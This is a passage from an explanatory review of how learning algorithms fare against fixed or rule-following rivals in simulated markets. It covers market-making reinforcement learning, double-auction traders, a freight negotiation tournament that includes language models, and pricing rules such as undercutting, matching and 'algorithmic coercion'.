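Machine-learning researchers now study the same problem as performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it later learns from. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, and optimal if it performs best once its influence on the data is counted. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, but the model may still be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable estimate is $\mu$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1+\varepsilon^2)$,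 where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the model shifts the data. The shortfall grows without limit as $\mu$ does. If the model does not affect the data, stable and optimal models are the same, so a seller too small to move the market price does not face this shortfall.

### A learner that saw only its own trades

Limited feedback is less of an obstacle when the learner can practise without losing much money. Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) tested this in a simulation at JPMorgan, in *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*. Market makers, or dealers, quote one price for buying a security and a higher one for selling it, and they earn the difference. In each round, 20 investors each placed a one-unit order with whichever dealer offered the better price. The learner saw its own trades, the total trading volume and a reference price from an exchange,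 but never its rival's quotes.

Each dealer set its margin at $1 + \epsilon$ times the exchange's, so $\epsilon = -0.5$ meant half the exchange's margin. Dealers also chose how much of their accumulated stock to offload on the exchange, which is called hedging and costs money. The learner used proximal policy optimization, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, and trained against one rival until its policy settled. Ganesh and colleagues then measured both dealers' profits over at least 5,000 rounds, averaged across five training runs.

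Two kinds of rival used fixed strategies. "Persistent" dealers always quoted the same margin, and "random" dealers drew a new one each round. The learner earned more than each of the four fixed rivals it met, by 29.3 to 76.2 per round in the study's units. These figures are the learner's lead over each rival, and the study did not measure the deviation gain.

The paper did check how close the learner, which did not see its rival's quotes, came to the best response. If $F(\epsilon)$ is the chance that the rival quotes $\epsilon$ or less, the margin income from quoting $\epsilon$ is proportional to $(1+\epsilon)(1-F(\epsilon))$, ignoring ties. Against a dealer drawing random quotes between −1 and 1, the best quote is 0, and the learner averaged −0.03. When the dealer drew between −0.5 and 0.5, the best quote was −0.25, and the learner averaged about −0.20.

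The learner did less well against the persistent dealer at 0. A steady quote just below 0 would have won every order at nearly the full exchange margin, but the learner's quotes averaged −0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If they followed a bell curve that wide, −0.22 would be almost exactly the best average, because aiming closer to 0 would lose too many orders. The learner would then earn about 70% of the exchange margin per order, so much of the shortfall from the full margin would come from the variation in its quotes. Some of that variation was useful, since the learner had learned to cut one of its two margins to attract trades that offset its stock.

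The third kind of rival, the "adaptive" dealer, kept a running table of how much trade each quote had brought and gave more weight to recent rounds, which makes it a standard learner. Its designers set its target market share and risk aversion, and the results depended heavily on both.

| Adaptive dealer's risk aversion | Learner's lead, 25% share target | Learner's lead, 50% share target |
|---|---|---|
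| 0 | 81.24 | −4.40 |
| 1 | 94.09 | 5.64 |
| 2 | 92.47 | 26.42 |

With no risk aversion and a target of 50% of the market, the adaptive dealer finished slightly ahead of the learner. A 25% target left most of the orders to the learner. A risk-averse dealer also gives up margin to shed stock, while the learner was rewarded for total profit, the measure used to compare them. The learner's large leads therefore partly reflect the objectives set for the adaptive dealer.

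The learner practiced only in a simulator. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) warns that what an agent learns in simulators with artificial traders is limited by how well those traders imitate real ones.

### How fast rivals can change before the learner loses track

When rivals keep changing, a learner can keep finding the right action just after it has stopped being right. Vidal and Durfee (2000), in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, gave an equation for this. The learner's error $e$ is the probability that its action is not the best one, given what the others are doing. Four quantities, each a probability per round, determine the next error:

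- the change rate $c$, that the learner replaces a wrong action with any other;
- the learning rate $l$, that it replaces a wrong action with the right one;
- the retention rate $r$, that it keeps a right action;
- the volatility $v$, that the right action itself changes. (In their earlier work the word meant how often prices changed.)

With $A$ possible actions, the expected error in the next round is

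$$e' = 1 - r + v\,\frac{Ar - 1}{A - 1} + e\left[r - l + v\,\frac{A(l - r) + l - c}{A - 1}\right].$$

Vidal and Durfee give an example with 20 actions, $c = 1$, $l = 0.3$, $r = 1$ and $v = 0.2$, for which the equation becomes $e' = 0.2 + 0.545e$. A learner that starts by choosing at random has an error of 0.95. Its error falls to 0.72, then 0.59, and settles at 0.44, where changes in the best action offset what it continues to learn.

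The same equation shows how much change a learner can tolerate. The slow learner below has $l = c = 0.005$, the values Vidal and Durfee fitted to a simple reinforcement learner in a simulated market.

| Chance per round that the best action changes | Final error, fast learner ($l = 0.3$) | Final error, slow learner ($l = 0.005$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 0.03 | 9% | 82% |
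| 0.2 | 44% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 95% |

To keep the error near 10%, the best action can change no more than about once every 30 rounds for the fast learner and once every 1,800 for the slow one. For small errors, the volatility a learner can tolerate is roughly the acceptable error times its learning rate. Against fixed rivals, both learners eventually reach zero error, but getting from 95% to 10% takes the fast one 7 rounds and the slow one about 450. A shop that learned at the slow rate and updated its price once a day would need well over a year.

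A rival's price change matters only if it changes the learner's best action. Vidal and Durfee call the probability that it does so the rival's impact, $I$. If rival $j$ changes its action with probability $m_j$ in a round, then

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - I_j m_j).$$

Ash has $m = 0$ and adds nothing. Vidal and Durfee estimated one seller's impact on the other at 0.17 in a test market with two sellers, 20 possible prices and a buyer that always took the cheaper offer. A rival in that market could change its price in about one round out of six and still leave a fast learner with an error below 10%. The learner's impact on its rival also matters, because the rival keeps changing if the learner keeps disturbing it. In a two-agent example, this impact affected the learner's final error more than the rival's impact on the learner did.

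The equation is better for rough comparisons than for forecasts. Vidal and Durfee chose the learning and change rates to match the simulated results, so the close fit they report is weak evidence that the equation can predict a new market. The equation also treats all wrong actions as equally wrong, so Dale's €27 would count the same as €40, although €27 captures most of the gain.

### Signs that a learner has stopped short

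The clearest sign that the learner may miss the gain is a result that depends on where it started. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) simulates two sellers that each try random prices for a while and then repeatedly fit a demand line to their own sales. It shows that the first phase is mathematically equivalent to a starting belief about demand. The equilibrium price was 0.67, and the price that maximised joint profit was 1. In 2,500 runs in which both sellers began around 0.66, roughly a quarter ended near the equilibrium and the rest near 1. Both sellers were learning, so these numbers do not carry over to fixed rivals, but the learner can still be checked by restarting it from several prices or beliefs and comparing where it ends up.

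Another test is to have the learner experiment more. In Baek and colleagues' simulations, wider variation in the first phase moved prices closer to the equilibrium. Wu and Zeevi found that sellers who ignored each other's prices could settle at many different price levels if their experiments tapered off, but converged on the equilibrium if they kept experimenting enough. They describe the high prices that can result from too little exploration as "failures to learn". An observer should therefore check a learner's price history before concluding that its steady, high price is strategic. If the price has hardly varied, or has varied only when rivals' prices did, the learner has little evidence about what it would earn at other prices.

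The learner stuck at 15 units predicted its price perfectly, so accurate predictions don't show that a learner will find the gain. It is more informative to check what the learner expects from an action it has avoided, then make it take that action for long enough to compare the result with the expectation. At 30 units, a single day would have shown a price of 90 where the learner expected 30.

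## Testing the learner against well-tuned and unfamiliar rivals

Dale gained €20 a day beside Ash, but would have gained nothing if both shops had already settled at €25. So a learner may do well in a test because it is good or because the test's designer set up the rivals badly, and nobody can tell which from the size of the gain alone.

Researchers who study simulated markets have a procedure that helps to separate the two:

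1. Tune the rivals. List the settings their software allows, and simulate the market with many combinations of those settings.
2. Find an equilibrium among these settings, which may be a mixture of several.
3. Put the learner in one seat, hold everyone else to the equilibrium mixture, and train it.
4. Measure the learner's deviation gain over the equilibrium mixture in new simulations.
5. Measure the gain again beside rivals that the learner never met in training.

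Tuning can take a lot of simulation. Wright (2016) calculates in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that 25 traders choosing among 10 settings can form 52,451,256 combinations. A standard shortcut reduces this to 7,150 by letting one trader choose freely and making the other 24 choose in blocks of six. Because the shortcut can produce a false equilibrium, Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, also checked whether a single trader in the full market could gain by switching settings.

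### The continuous double auction and its simple traders

Most of the evidence comes from simulations of the continuous double auction, the mechanism that stock exchanges such as the New York Stock Exchange use. Buyers and sellers can post an order with a price at any moment. The highest standing offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest standing offer to sell is the ask. When a new order meets a standing one, the two trade immediately at the older order's price. If the ask is 103 and a new buyer offers 104, the buyer pays 103.

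Each trader decides how much surplus to hold out for, meaning the difference between the price and what the share is worth to that trader. Holding out for more makes each trade more valuable but less likely.

A zero-intelligence (ZI) trader sets its prices at random. Gode and Sunder introduced it in 1993 to show that a double auction can allocate goods almost efficiently even when the traders use hardly any information. The trader draws a surplus from a set range and prices its order to earn that surplus. In one of Wright's examples, a share has a public value of 102 but is worth 107 to the trader. If the trader draws 7.1 from a range of 5 to 10, it offers to buy at 99.9 or to sell at 114.1. Later versions add a threshold, so that the trader accepts a standing order that already offers, say, half the surplus it wanted. The range and the threshold never change, so a ZI trader is close to a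 fixed rival, although the threshold makes it respond a little to standing orders.

The Gjerstad-Dickhaut (GD) trader, which dates from 1998, estimates its chances from recent orders. Boadway (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Continuous Double Auction and the Trading Agents Competition*, gives the estimate for a seller that is thinking of asking a price $p$:

$$f(p) = \frac{A(p) + B(p)}{A(p) + B(p) + U(p)}.$$

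Here $A(p)$ counts recent asks at $p$ or higher that led to a trade, $B(p)$ counts bids at $p$ or higher, and $U(p)$ counts asks at $p$ or lower that found no buyer. The trader multiplies this estimated chance by the surplus it would earn and picks the price with the highest expected surplus. Suppose a share is worth 100 to the seller. If the counts at 110 are 6, 4 and 10, the chance is 50% and the expected surplus is 5. If the counts at 105 are 9, 7 and 4, the chance is 80% but the expected surplus is 4, so the seller asks for 110. Because the counts change with the market, a GD trader behaves like a standard learner.

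### Early wins and the objection to them

Tesauro and Das (2001) helped establish the usual test for such strategies, which is to place one trader using a new strategy among several using an old one and see whether it earns more than it would with the old strategy. They found that adaptive traders did earn more in a market of ZI traders. At about the same time, according to De Luca and Cliff (2011), IBM researchers reported that software traders consistently outperformed people. The programs were a modified GD and ZIP, a descendant of ZI that raises or lowers its profit margin according to how its orders fare. Tesauro and Bredin (2001), in *Strategic Sequential Bidding in Auctions using Dynamic Programming*, then extended GD, which maximizes profit on the next trade, into GDX, which also plans for later trades. GDX behaves like GD when it gives future profits little weight and clearly outperforms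 GD when it gives them nearly full weight.

Schvartzman and Wellman (2009) used reinforcement learning. They fixed the other traders' strategies, trained one trader by Q-learning, and obtained policies that gained by deviating from each of ZI, ZIP and GDX. Each time Q-learning found a better policy, they added it to the available strategies, computed a new equilibrium and trained a new learner against that, until Q-learning could find no further improvement. By the end, the rivals included policies learned in earlier rounds, which made them much harder to beat than the original traders.

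Wright and Wellman object that the earlier studies compared each new strategy with a single ZI setting that nobody had tuned, and so may have beaten only a weak opponent. Boadway's experiments show how this can happen. In one, a learner trading beside five GD traders began with a surplus below 600 while the GD buyers earned close to 800, and it overtook them after about 100 rounds of testing. But Boadway states that the GD traders had not been optimized, and they did badly in that small market even without a learner. A lone GD buyer among five traders with a fixed mark-up earned 165, while the other buyers averaged 510.5. Boadway's learner improved, but overtaking untuned GD traders is weak evidence that it would overtake well-tuned ones.

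The ranking of strategies can also depend on the market where they are tested. In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, Cliff ran more than 3.4 million simulated sessions with a later champion, the Adaptive-Aggressive strategy. Simpler strategies routinely outperformed it when supply and demand varied over time.

### How much of the gain survives tuning

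Wright ran the same learning algorithms against tuned and untuned ZI traders in a market with 25 traders and a market maker. The untuned rivals used an arbitrary half-and-half mix of two ZI settings, and the tuned rivals used an equilibrium mix drawn from 13 settings. The table gives the payoff of the rivals' own mix, followed by the payoff of the best policy Q-learning found.

| Average visits to the market per trader | Among untuned rivals | Gain | Among tuned rivals | Gain |
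|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.68 → 61.11 | 12% | 63.74 → 65.55 | 3% |
| 2 | 193.53 → 231.88 | 20% | 231.88 → 242.24 | 4% |
| 5 | 431.71 → 471.85 | 9% | 426.65 → 422.70 | −1% |

All three gains over untuned rivals were statistically significant, but none of the differences among tuned rivals were. The gains over untuned rivals make it less likely that Q-learning was too weak to find a better policy. The exact percentages matter less, because another arbitrary mix would have given different ones.

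Wright also found two ways in which a test can overstate the benefit of learning. In one version of the market, the learner could choose at each visit whether to buy or sell, while a coin toss made that choice for everyone else. Among the tuned rivals, the best learned policy then earned 117.90 in the first market, compared with 63.74 for the rivals' own mix, 385.13 compared with 231.88 in the second, and 561.23 compared with 426.65 in the third. Without the choice, learners had gained almost nothing over the same rivals, so nearly all of this gain came from being able to choose. Something similar may happen when a company replaces an old pricing program with a learning system that can also change prices more often. To measure what learning itself contributes, the company would have to let the old program change its prices just as often.

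The other problem is that picking the best of several results favors lucky ones. Wright saved a snapshot of each policy at 12 points in its training and reported the best one. Some of these snapshots seemed to beat the equilibrium but did no better than it when Wright simulated them again. This is why the fourth step of the procedure calls for new simulations.

Wright and Wellman later ran a larger version of the test, with 16 ZI traders and a market maker. They drew up 101 lists of one to ten ZI settings, found the equilibria for each list, and trained a Q-learner for a million simulated games against each of the 20 distinct equilibria. The learner could use the profit available at the current quote, its own valuation of the next share, recent trade prices and the time since the last trade. It found a profitable deviation from every equilibrium. The gain tended to shrink as the lists grew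 longer and the ZI traders became better tuned. It averaged 4.4 for lists of eight settings and 4.7 for the full list of ten, where the payoff was about 462, so the gain was roughly 1%. The smallest gain in the study was 3.0.

A small gain therefore remained. On average the learner also gained 3.0 to 4.4 more than a trader that switched to the best of the ten ZI settings, and this difference stayed about the same however well tuned the rivals were. Wright and Wellman attribute this difference to the learner's ability to respond to the state of the market. Against ZI traders that held out for a surplus of about 400, the learner held out for less on 56% of its visits and more on 26%. The measured gain is a lower bound, because the Q-learner sorted each numerical observation into just three ranges and a modern deep-learning system might find a larger gain.

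Real legacy systems are seldom in equilibrium, so a firm that installs a learner may well earn much more than an extra 1%. But it could often get most of that gain by retuning its existing software. Dale, for example, could charge €25 without a learning system. A useful test therefore first measures the gain from the best available setting of the old program, and counts only the gain beyond that as the learner's contribution.

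### From training partners to strangers

Even a learner that beats well-tuned rivals may have learned something that works only against them. In the two-seller market described earlier, a learner that trained beside a rival fixed at an output of 20 produces 35 units and earns 225 more than it did when it produced 20. If it then moves, without retraining, to a market where the rival produces 45, its 35 units earn 350, which is 150 less than its old output of 20 would have earned there.

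An early measure of the problem came from DeepMind in 2017, when Lanctot and co-authors, among them Pérolat, Silver and Graepel, introduced joint-policy correlation. They were studying agents that learn independently and treat one another as part of the environment. To calculate the measure for a two-player game, researchers train the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed. Each run produces one policy for each seat. They then play every first-seat policy with every second-seat policy and put the average rewards in a square table. Pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal, and pairs of strangers lie off it. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average off it, the proportion of reward lost with strangers is

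$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

If training partners average 30 points together and strangers average 21, for example, the loss is 30%. The strangers learned the same game by the same method, so a large loss means that the agents had learned to rely on habits peculiar to their partners. The DeepMind team found that independent learners did overfit to their partners. To counter this, the team trained each new policy against a mixture of earlier policies, so that it could not depend on any one policy's habits.

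The measure needs adapting for a market with fixed rivals, because some rivals leave less profit available than others. The learner in the example above earned 1,225 against its training rival and 350 against the new one, a drop of 71%, but no policy could have earned more than 506.25 against the new rival. It is fairer to compare the 350 with that maximum, which puts the loss at 31%, and with the 500 that the old output would have earned, which shows whether any of the advantage transferred.

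### A freight market with nine negotiators

Joint-policy correlation changes only the random seed, but a deployed learner may also face more rivals than it trained with, or fewer customers. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) reports a tournament that varied the numbers of rivals and customers in a simulated freight market, where shippers hire carriers. Every shipper negotiated a price with every carrier at the same time, in up to 12 alternating turns. Carriers could only lower their offers, and shippers could only raise theirs.

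Agreeing on a price did not guarantee a deal. After the negotiations, a standard matching procedure paired each shipper with at most one carrier. Shippers preferred the lowest price they had agreed to, and carriers preferred the highest. Unmatched carriers scored zero for the round, while matched carriers scored their agreed price minus the route's reference price, so their score could be negative.

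The team built nine negotiating programs, each with a shipper version and a carrier version. None changed its policy during the tournament. In the balanced market, all nine took part on both sides for 400 rounds. In the two scarce markets, one side had only seven programs, and the team ran 12 rounds for each of the 36 possible pairs left out. The table shows how often each carrier found a partner and its average margin in dollars over all rounds.

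| Carrier | How it negotiates | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | Imitates OPT2's offers, with a learned rule for accepting | 79%, 98.5 | 84%, 111.9 | 62%, 65.1 |
| RL | Reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations | 62%, 90.4 | 84%, 142.0 | 16%, 40.8 |
| OPT2 | As OPT, with a forecast of the other side's offers | 80%, 83.5 | 91%, 113.8 | 69%, 64.4 |
| OPT | Calculates the offer with the best expected result | 79%, 79.8 | 87%, 78.7 | 76%, 75.4 |
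| IS | Samples guesses about the other side's limit | 69%, 71.4 | 82%, 115.2 | 23%, 30.6 |
| ML | Imitates OPT2's offers | 89%, 46.4 | 94%, 61.4 | 86%, 59.9 |
| RL2 | Reinforcement learning against rival carriers | 92%, 28.7 | 93%, 35.5 | 92%, 36.4 |
| RV | As R, but weighs closing now against waiting | 92%, −21.8 | 93%, 0.2 | 89%, −40.4 |
| R | Follows a set schedule of concessions | 93%, −45.8 | 93%, −18.5 | 94%, −62.1 |

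In the balanced market, the differences among the top four programs (ML2, RL, OPT2 and OPT) were not statistically significant. The prices were synthetic and the team did not tune the programs for each market, so the dollar figures are not forecasts for real freight. All four researchers work for Freight Technologies, a company that develops this kind of software.

### The policy trained in isolation

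RL trained for 300,000 steps, negotiating with one shipper at a time. Its reward depended on the agreed price and was zero if there was no agreement. The shipper's program varied among five of the nine designs, so RL had some practice with different bargaining partners, but during training it never lost an agreed deal to another carrier.

This training worked well when carriers were scarce. As a carrier, RL then found a partner 84% of the time and beat all eight other carriers. When shippers were scarce, its match rate fell from 62% in the balanced market to 16%, and its average margin fell by 55%. The shortage alone cannot explain this, because seven shippers were enough to match 78% of the nine carriers, and R, which lost money on average, found a partner 94% of the time. IS also could not represent rival carriers, and its match rate fell to 23%. RL did not have this problem as a shipper.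 When carriers were scarce, it found one 63% of the time, compared with 66% to 71% for every other design except RL2.

Someone monitoring RL could easily miss the collapse, because the deals it still made were good. Unmatched rounds score zero, so the margin per completed deal is the average margin divided by the match rate.

| Market | RL's match rate | RL's margin per completed deal |
|---|---|---|
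| Carriers scarce | 84% | about $169 |
| Balanced | 62% | about $146 |
| Shippers scarce | 16% | about $255 |

The average margin on completed deals would have shown RL's best result in the market where it was losing most of its business. The monitor needs to compare the share of rounds in which RL ended without a partner with the share for other carriers in the same market. Logging failed negotiations separately from agreed prices that lost out in the matching would also help. Many failed negotiations would suggest that RL concedes too little to shippers, and many lost matches would mean that its rivals are agreeing on lower prices.

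Some of RL's remaining profit may have come from another program's mistakes. Carriers could not ask for more than 7.5% above the reference price, yet the few deals RL made when shippers were scarce averaged about 20% above it. RL must therefore have accepted some very generous offers from shippers. Some of these probably came from RL2, which overpaid badly as a shipper. If RL2's owner fixed it, RL might earn less without having changed.

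### The policy trained against rivals

RL2 used the same learning algorithm, but each training round included one or two rivals competing for a single partner. It received a penalty of 0.5 if it reached no agreement and 0.15 if it agreed on a price but lost the match to a rival. If it won the match, its reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the price.

As a carrier, RL2 kept its match rate at 92% or 93% in all three markets, but it earned little. Even when shippers were scarce, its average margin of $36.4 was slightly below the $40.8 of RL, which found a partner about a sixth as often. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues point out that the steady match rate does not prove that competitive training helped, because R and RV were almost as steady with no training.

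RL2 did worse as a shipper. The table gives average profits in dollars, with match rates in brackets.

| Shipper | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 1,124.8 (82%) | 779.2 (63%) | 1,233.7 (85%) |
| RL2 | 788.2 (81%) | 849.8 (81%) | 776.8 (84%) |
| The other seven | 1,038.8 to 1,094.4 (79–84%) | 795.4 to 891.6 (66–71%) | 1,109.8 to 1,240.8 (85–89%) |

RL2 lost significantly to all eight other shippers in the balanced market and again when shippers were scarce. In the balanced market, the other eight designs, from the simple schedule of R to the trained policy of RL, did not differ significantly from one another. When carriers were scarce, no shippers differed significantly, and RL2 rose to fifth place. Paying too much hurts a shipper less when paying less could leave it without a carrier.

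The team traced RL2's problem to one of its inputs, which measures how well the agent's other negotiations are going. In training, RL2 had only one negotiation at a time, so this input always had the same neutral value. In the tournament, RL2 had several negotiations at a time, but the code reset the input to the neutral value before every decision. RL2 therefore never learned to hold out for a better price when its other negotiations were going well. In one round the team examined, RL2's opening offer was about 94% of the highest price it could pay, and every carrier accepted immediately.

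The mismatch is real, but the team has not yet retrained RL2 to confirm that it caused the low profits. Another possible cause is the shortage of partners in training, where RL2 always had one or two rivals for a single partner, a far more severe shortage than any in the tournament. Generous offers may have been the right policy there, and RL2 may have kept making them in a market with seven or nine possible partners. The team rejects the idea that RL2's reward ignored price, since the reward for a win depended on it, but the shortage could still have had an effect. Retraining RL2 with a working input and a realistic number of partners, separately and then together, would show how much the mismatch and the shortage each contributed.

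RL2 looks healthy to a monitor at first because it almost always reaches a deal quickly, in every market. The warning signs are in the prices. Its first offers are close to its limit, the other side accepts them without bargaining, and in the balanced market it earns about $970 per completed deal as a shipper while the others earn between $1,250 and $1,370. A common safeguard is to raise an alarm when a system's inputs differ from its training data, but this would have missed the fault because the code set the faulty input to its training value. The monitor would have to compare the inputs with the actual state of the market and look for any that never change.

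### Language models in the same market

The team also tested nine openly available language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, each for 40 rounds as a carrier and 40 as a shipper. Their competitors were R, OPT2 and ML2. Against OPT2 and ML2, the models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Against R, they lost ten of 18 and won four. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had the highest average profit of any shipper in this part of the study. It made $1,264.1 against $1,163.1 for R, but the difference was not significant. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and each had a single fixed prompt, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would bargain.

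One of the four wins over R shows how a comparison with a weak rival can mislead. The largest DeepSeek-R1 model tested took about 92 seconds to answer on the team's workstation, over the 90-second limit. It found a partner in only 2.5% of rounds and had an average margin of −$0.4 as a carrier, but it counted as significantly better than R because R lost an average of $60.9 per round in these markets.

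## Predicting the outcome when rivals follow a pricing rule

Suppose Dale and Birch are the only two shops and both charge €30. Because Birch matches Dale's price of the day before, a cut to €25 earns Dale €120 on the first day and €70 a day after that, instead of a steady €100. Let $\delta$ be the weight Dale's system gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Staying at €30 beats a lasting cut if

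$$100 \ge (1-\delta)\cdot 120 + \delta\cdot 70,$$

which is true whenever $\delta$ is at least 0.4. Few sellers care so little about tomorrow, so Dale should leave its price alone. If both shops were already at €25, Dale could lead Birch upward. Raising its price to €30 would cost Dale €40 on the first day and add €30 on every day after that.

### How common such rules are

Most old pricing software resembles Birch's more than Ash's. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) sort commercial pricing rules by what triggers a price change. The most common trigger is a competitor's price. Amazon offers sellers a tool that matches the lowest price in the market, and other vendors sell tools that undercut chosen competitors by a fixed amount or percentage, often with a minimum price. Another type of rule lowers the price when the seller's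 own sales drop, so it reacts to Dale only after Dale has taken some customers. Time-based rules, such as raising the price at night, don't react to Dale, so a seller using one is a fixed rival.

A learning system also follows a fixed rule once its owner stops training it. The Q-learning program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) trained against other algorithms and stopped learning before the experiment began. By then it had learned to keep prices high, punish a price cut for one period, and then cooperate again.

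### Which way to lead

In the market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10, suppose the rival always best-responds to the learner's last output. If the learner keeps producing $q$, the rival produces $(90-q)/2$, and the learner earns

$$q\left(90 - q - \frac{90-q}{2}\right) = \frac{q\,(90-q)}{2}.$$

The learner's profit is largest at $q = 45$. The rival then produces 22.5 and the price is 32.50. The learner earns 1,012.50, compared with 900 in equilibrium, and the rival earns 506.25. If the rival's output were instead fixed at 45, the two profits would be swapped.

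The learner loses profit at first when it takes this lead. If both firms start at the equilibrium output of 30 and the learner jumps to 45, the rival still produces 30 in the first period, so the learner earns only 675, which is 225 less than before. It needs two periods at the higher profit to recover that loss. After that, the learner can still raise its profit for one period by cutting output. With the rival at 22.5, it could produce 33.75 and earn about 1,139, a gain of 127. But the rival would respond by producing more, and the learner would lose 253 in the period when it went back to 45.

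A learner that considers only the current period's profit takes that gain every time and drifts back to an output of 30. If it puts a weight of $\delta$ on the next period's profit, its best long-run output is $90/(3-\delta)$, which is 30 when $\delta$ is 0, 36 when it is 0.5, and close to 45 when it is close to 1. Whether the learner leads therefore depends partly on $\delta$, which its owner chose.

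Leading lowered the price here, from 40 to 32.50. With a different rule it would do the opposite.

| Rival's rule | Learner's best steady output | Price | Learner's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always produce 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Best-respond to the learner's last output | 45 | 32.50 | 1,012.50 | 506.25 |
| Copy the learner's last output | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.50 | 1,012.50 |

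The learner earns the same beside either of the last two rivals, but buyers pay 32.50 when the rival cuts its output in response to the learner's expansion and 55 when it copies the learner. If the rival changes its output by $k$ units for each unit the learner adds, the learner's best steady output $q$ satisfies $90 - r - (2+k)\,q = 0$, where $r$ is the rival's output. The learner therefore gains by producing more against the rival that cuts back ($k = -\tfrac12$) and less against the one that copies ($k = 1$). Price-matching software is a kind of copying, which is why people mostly worry that it will lead to high prices.

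### Q-learning against simple pricing rules

Wang and colleagues simulated two sellers of similar products, each with a unit cost of 1. The equilibrium price was 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.92. The sellers could choose among ten evenly spaced prices in that range. One seller always used Q-learning and remembered both prices from the previous period. The other used either Q-learning or a rule that undercut the learner's last price by one step, about 0.05. Wang and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times and later tried a rule that matched the learner's price.

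| The learner's rival | Rival's price | Rival's profit | Learner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Q-learner | 1.787 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Undercutting rule | 1.870 | 0.361 | about 0.312 |
| Matching rule | 1.914 | 0.337 | about 0.337 |

The paper reports only the rival's profits. The learner's profits against the two pricing rules follow from the paper's demand formula, and its profit against another Q-learner follows from symmetry.

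Prices are highest when the learner's rival follows a pricing rule, so buyers do worst in that case. A seller using the undercutting rule earns 13% more than it would with Q-learning. The learner it faces earns less than that seller, but still much more than the roughly 0.22 it would earn in equilibrium. Wang and colleagues write that simple rules may "benefit all sellers". In this market the matching rule does, but the undercutting rule leaves the learner earning slightly less than it would against another Q-learner.

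The learner accepts being undercut because cutting its price in response would cost it more profit. By the same demand formula, a sudden cut from 1.92 to 1.67 would raise its profit to about 0.39 for one period. The rule would then set a price of 1.62, and a learner that had returned to 1.92 would earn about 0.18.

Two Q-learners find it harder to reach high prices than a Q-learner facing a rule-follower, because both begin by experimenting at random. The best reply to a random price is a low one, so both lower their prices. Low prices then earn less than expected because the other seller's price is also low, and both programs move up to middling prices and stay there. A rule-follower does not experiment, so the Q-learner beside it can learn that its rival always charges one step less than the Q-learner did in the previous period. When Wang and colleagues forced the learner to cut its price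 by five steps, it returned immediately to the top price. It also stayed at the top price when they forced the rule-follower to cut, whereas two Q-learners went through several periods of lower prices after a forced cut.

The Q-learner settled after about 40,000 periods against a rival that followed the pricing rule, compared with 350,000 against another Q-learner. Part of the difference is because Wang and colleagues made experimentation fade nearly seven times as fast in the runs with the rule. Even 40,000 periods would take nearly eight weeks at one price change every two minutes, a pace one repricing vendor advertises, and more than a century at one change a day.

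The result also held for two deep-learning methods. For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues estimated demand for five competing products from the clicks and purchases of 25,339 customers of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. They then simulated the sellers, without running the pricing programs on the platform itself. One seller earned 4.9% more with the undercutting rule than with Q-learning when one of its four competitors was learning and three used rules, and 3.9% more when two were learning and two used rules.

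All of this depends on customers not simply buying the cheapest product. In the December 2025 revision of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that when products are nearly identical, the two programs fall into Edgeworth price cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. In the kettle market, for example, if every customer buys the cheapest kettle and Birch undercuts by €1, Dale sells nothing on any day it leads. Dale therefore does better to undercut Birch in turn, until the margin is so thin that giving up a day's sales to reset the price costs little.

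### Faster pricing and "algorithmic coercion"

The rule in those simulations was an ordinary one that nobody had designed to exploit a learner. Brown and MacKay have studied how much a firm could gain by choosing its rule deliberately, especially if it can also change prices faster than its rivals. Their *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) uses high-frequency data to show that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. It also shows in a model that simple algorithms of this kind can raise prices even when the firms are competing.

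Brown and MacKay's later model, in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), has one fast firm and one slow one. The slow firm sets a price at the start of each period and cannot change it until the next. The fast firm's algorithm sees that price and can respond within the period. If the period is an hour and the algorithm takes 15 minutes to respond, its response is in force for three quarters of the period. They call this share $\alpha$. The fast firm is also committed to its algorithm, because it reprograms the software only occasionally. The slow firm maximizes only its current-period profit, which rules out ordinary collusion.

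In their main example each firm sells 1 unit, minus 0.75 times its own price, plus 0.5 times its rival's price, at no cost.

| What the fast firm's algorithm provides | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant response only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
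| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| (Collusion, for comparison) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

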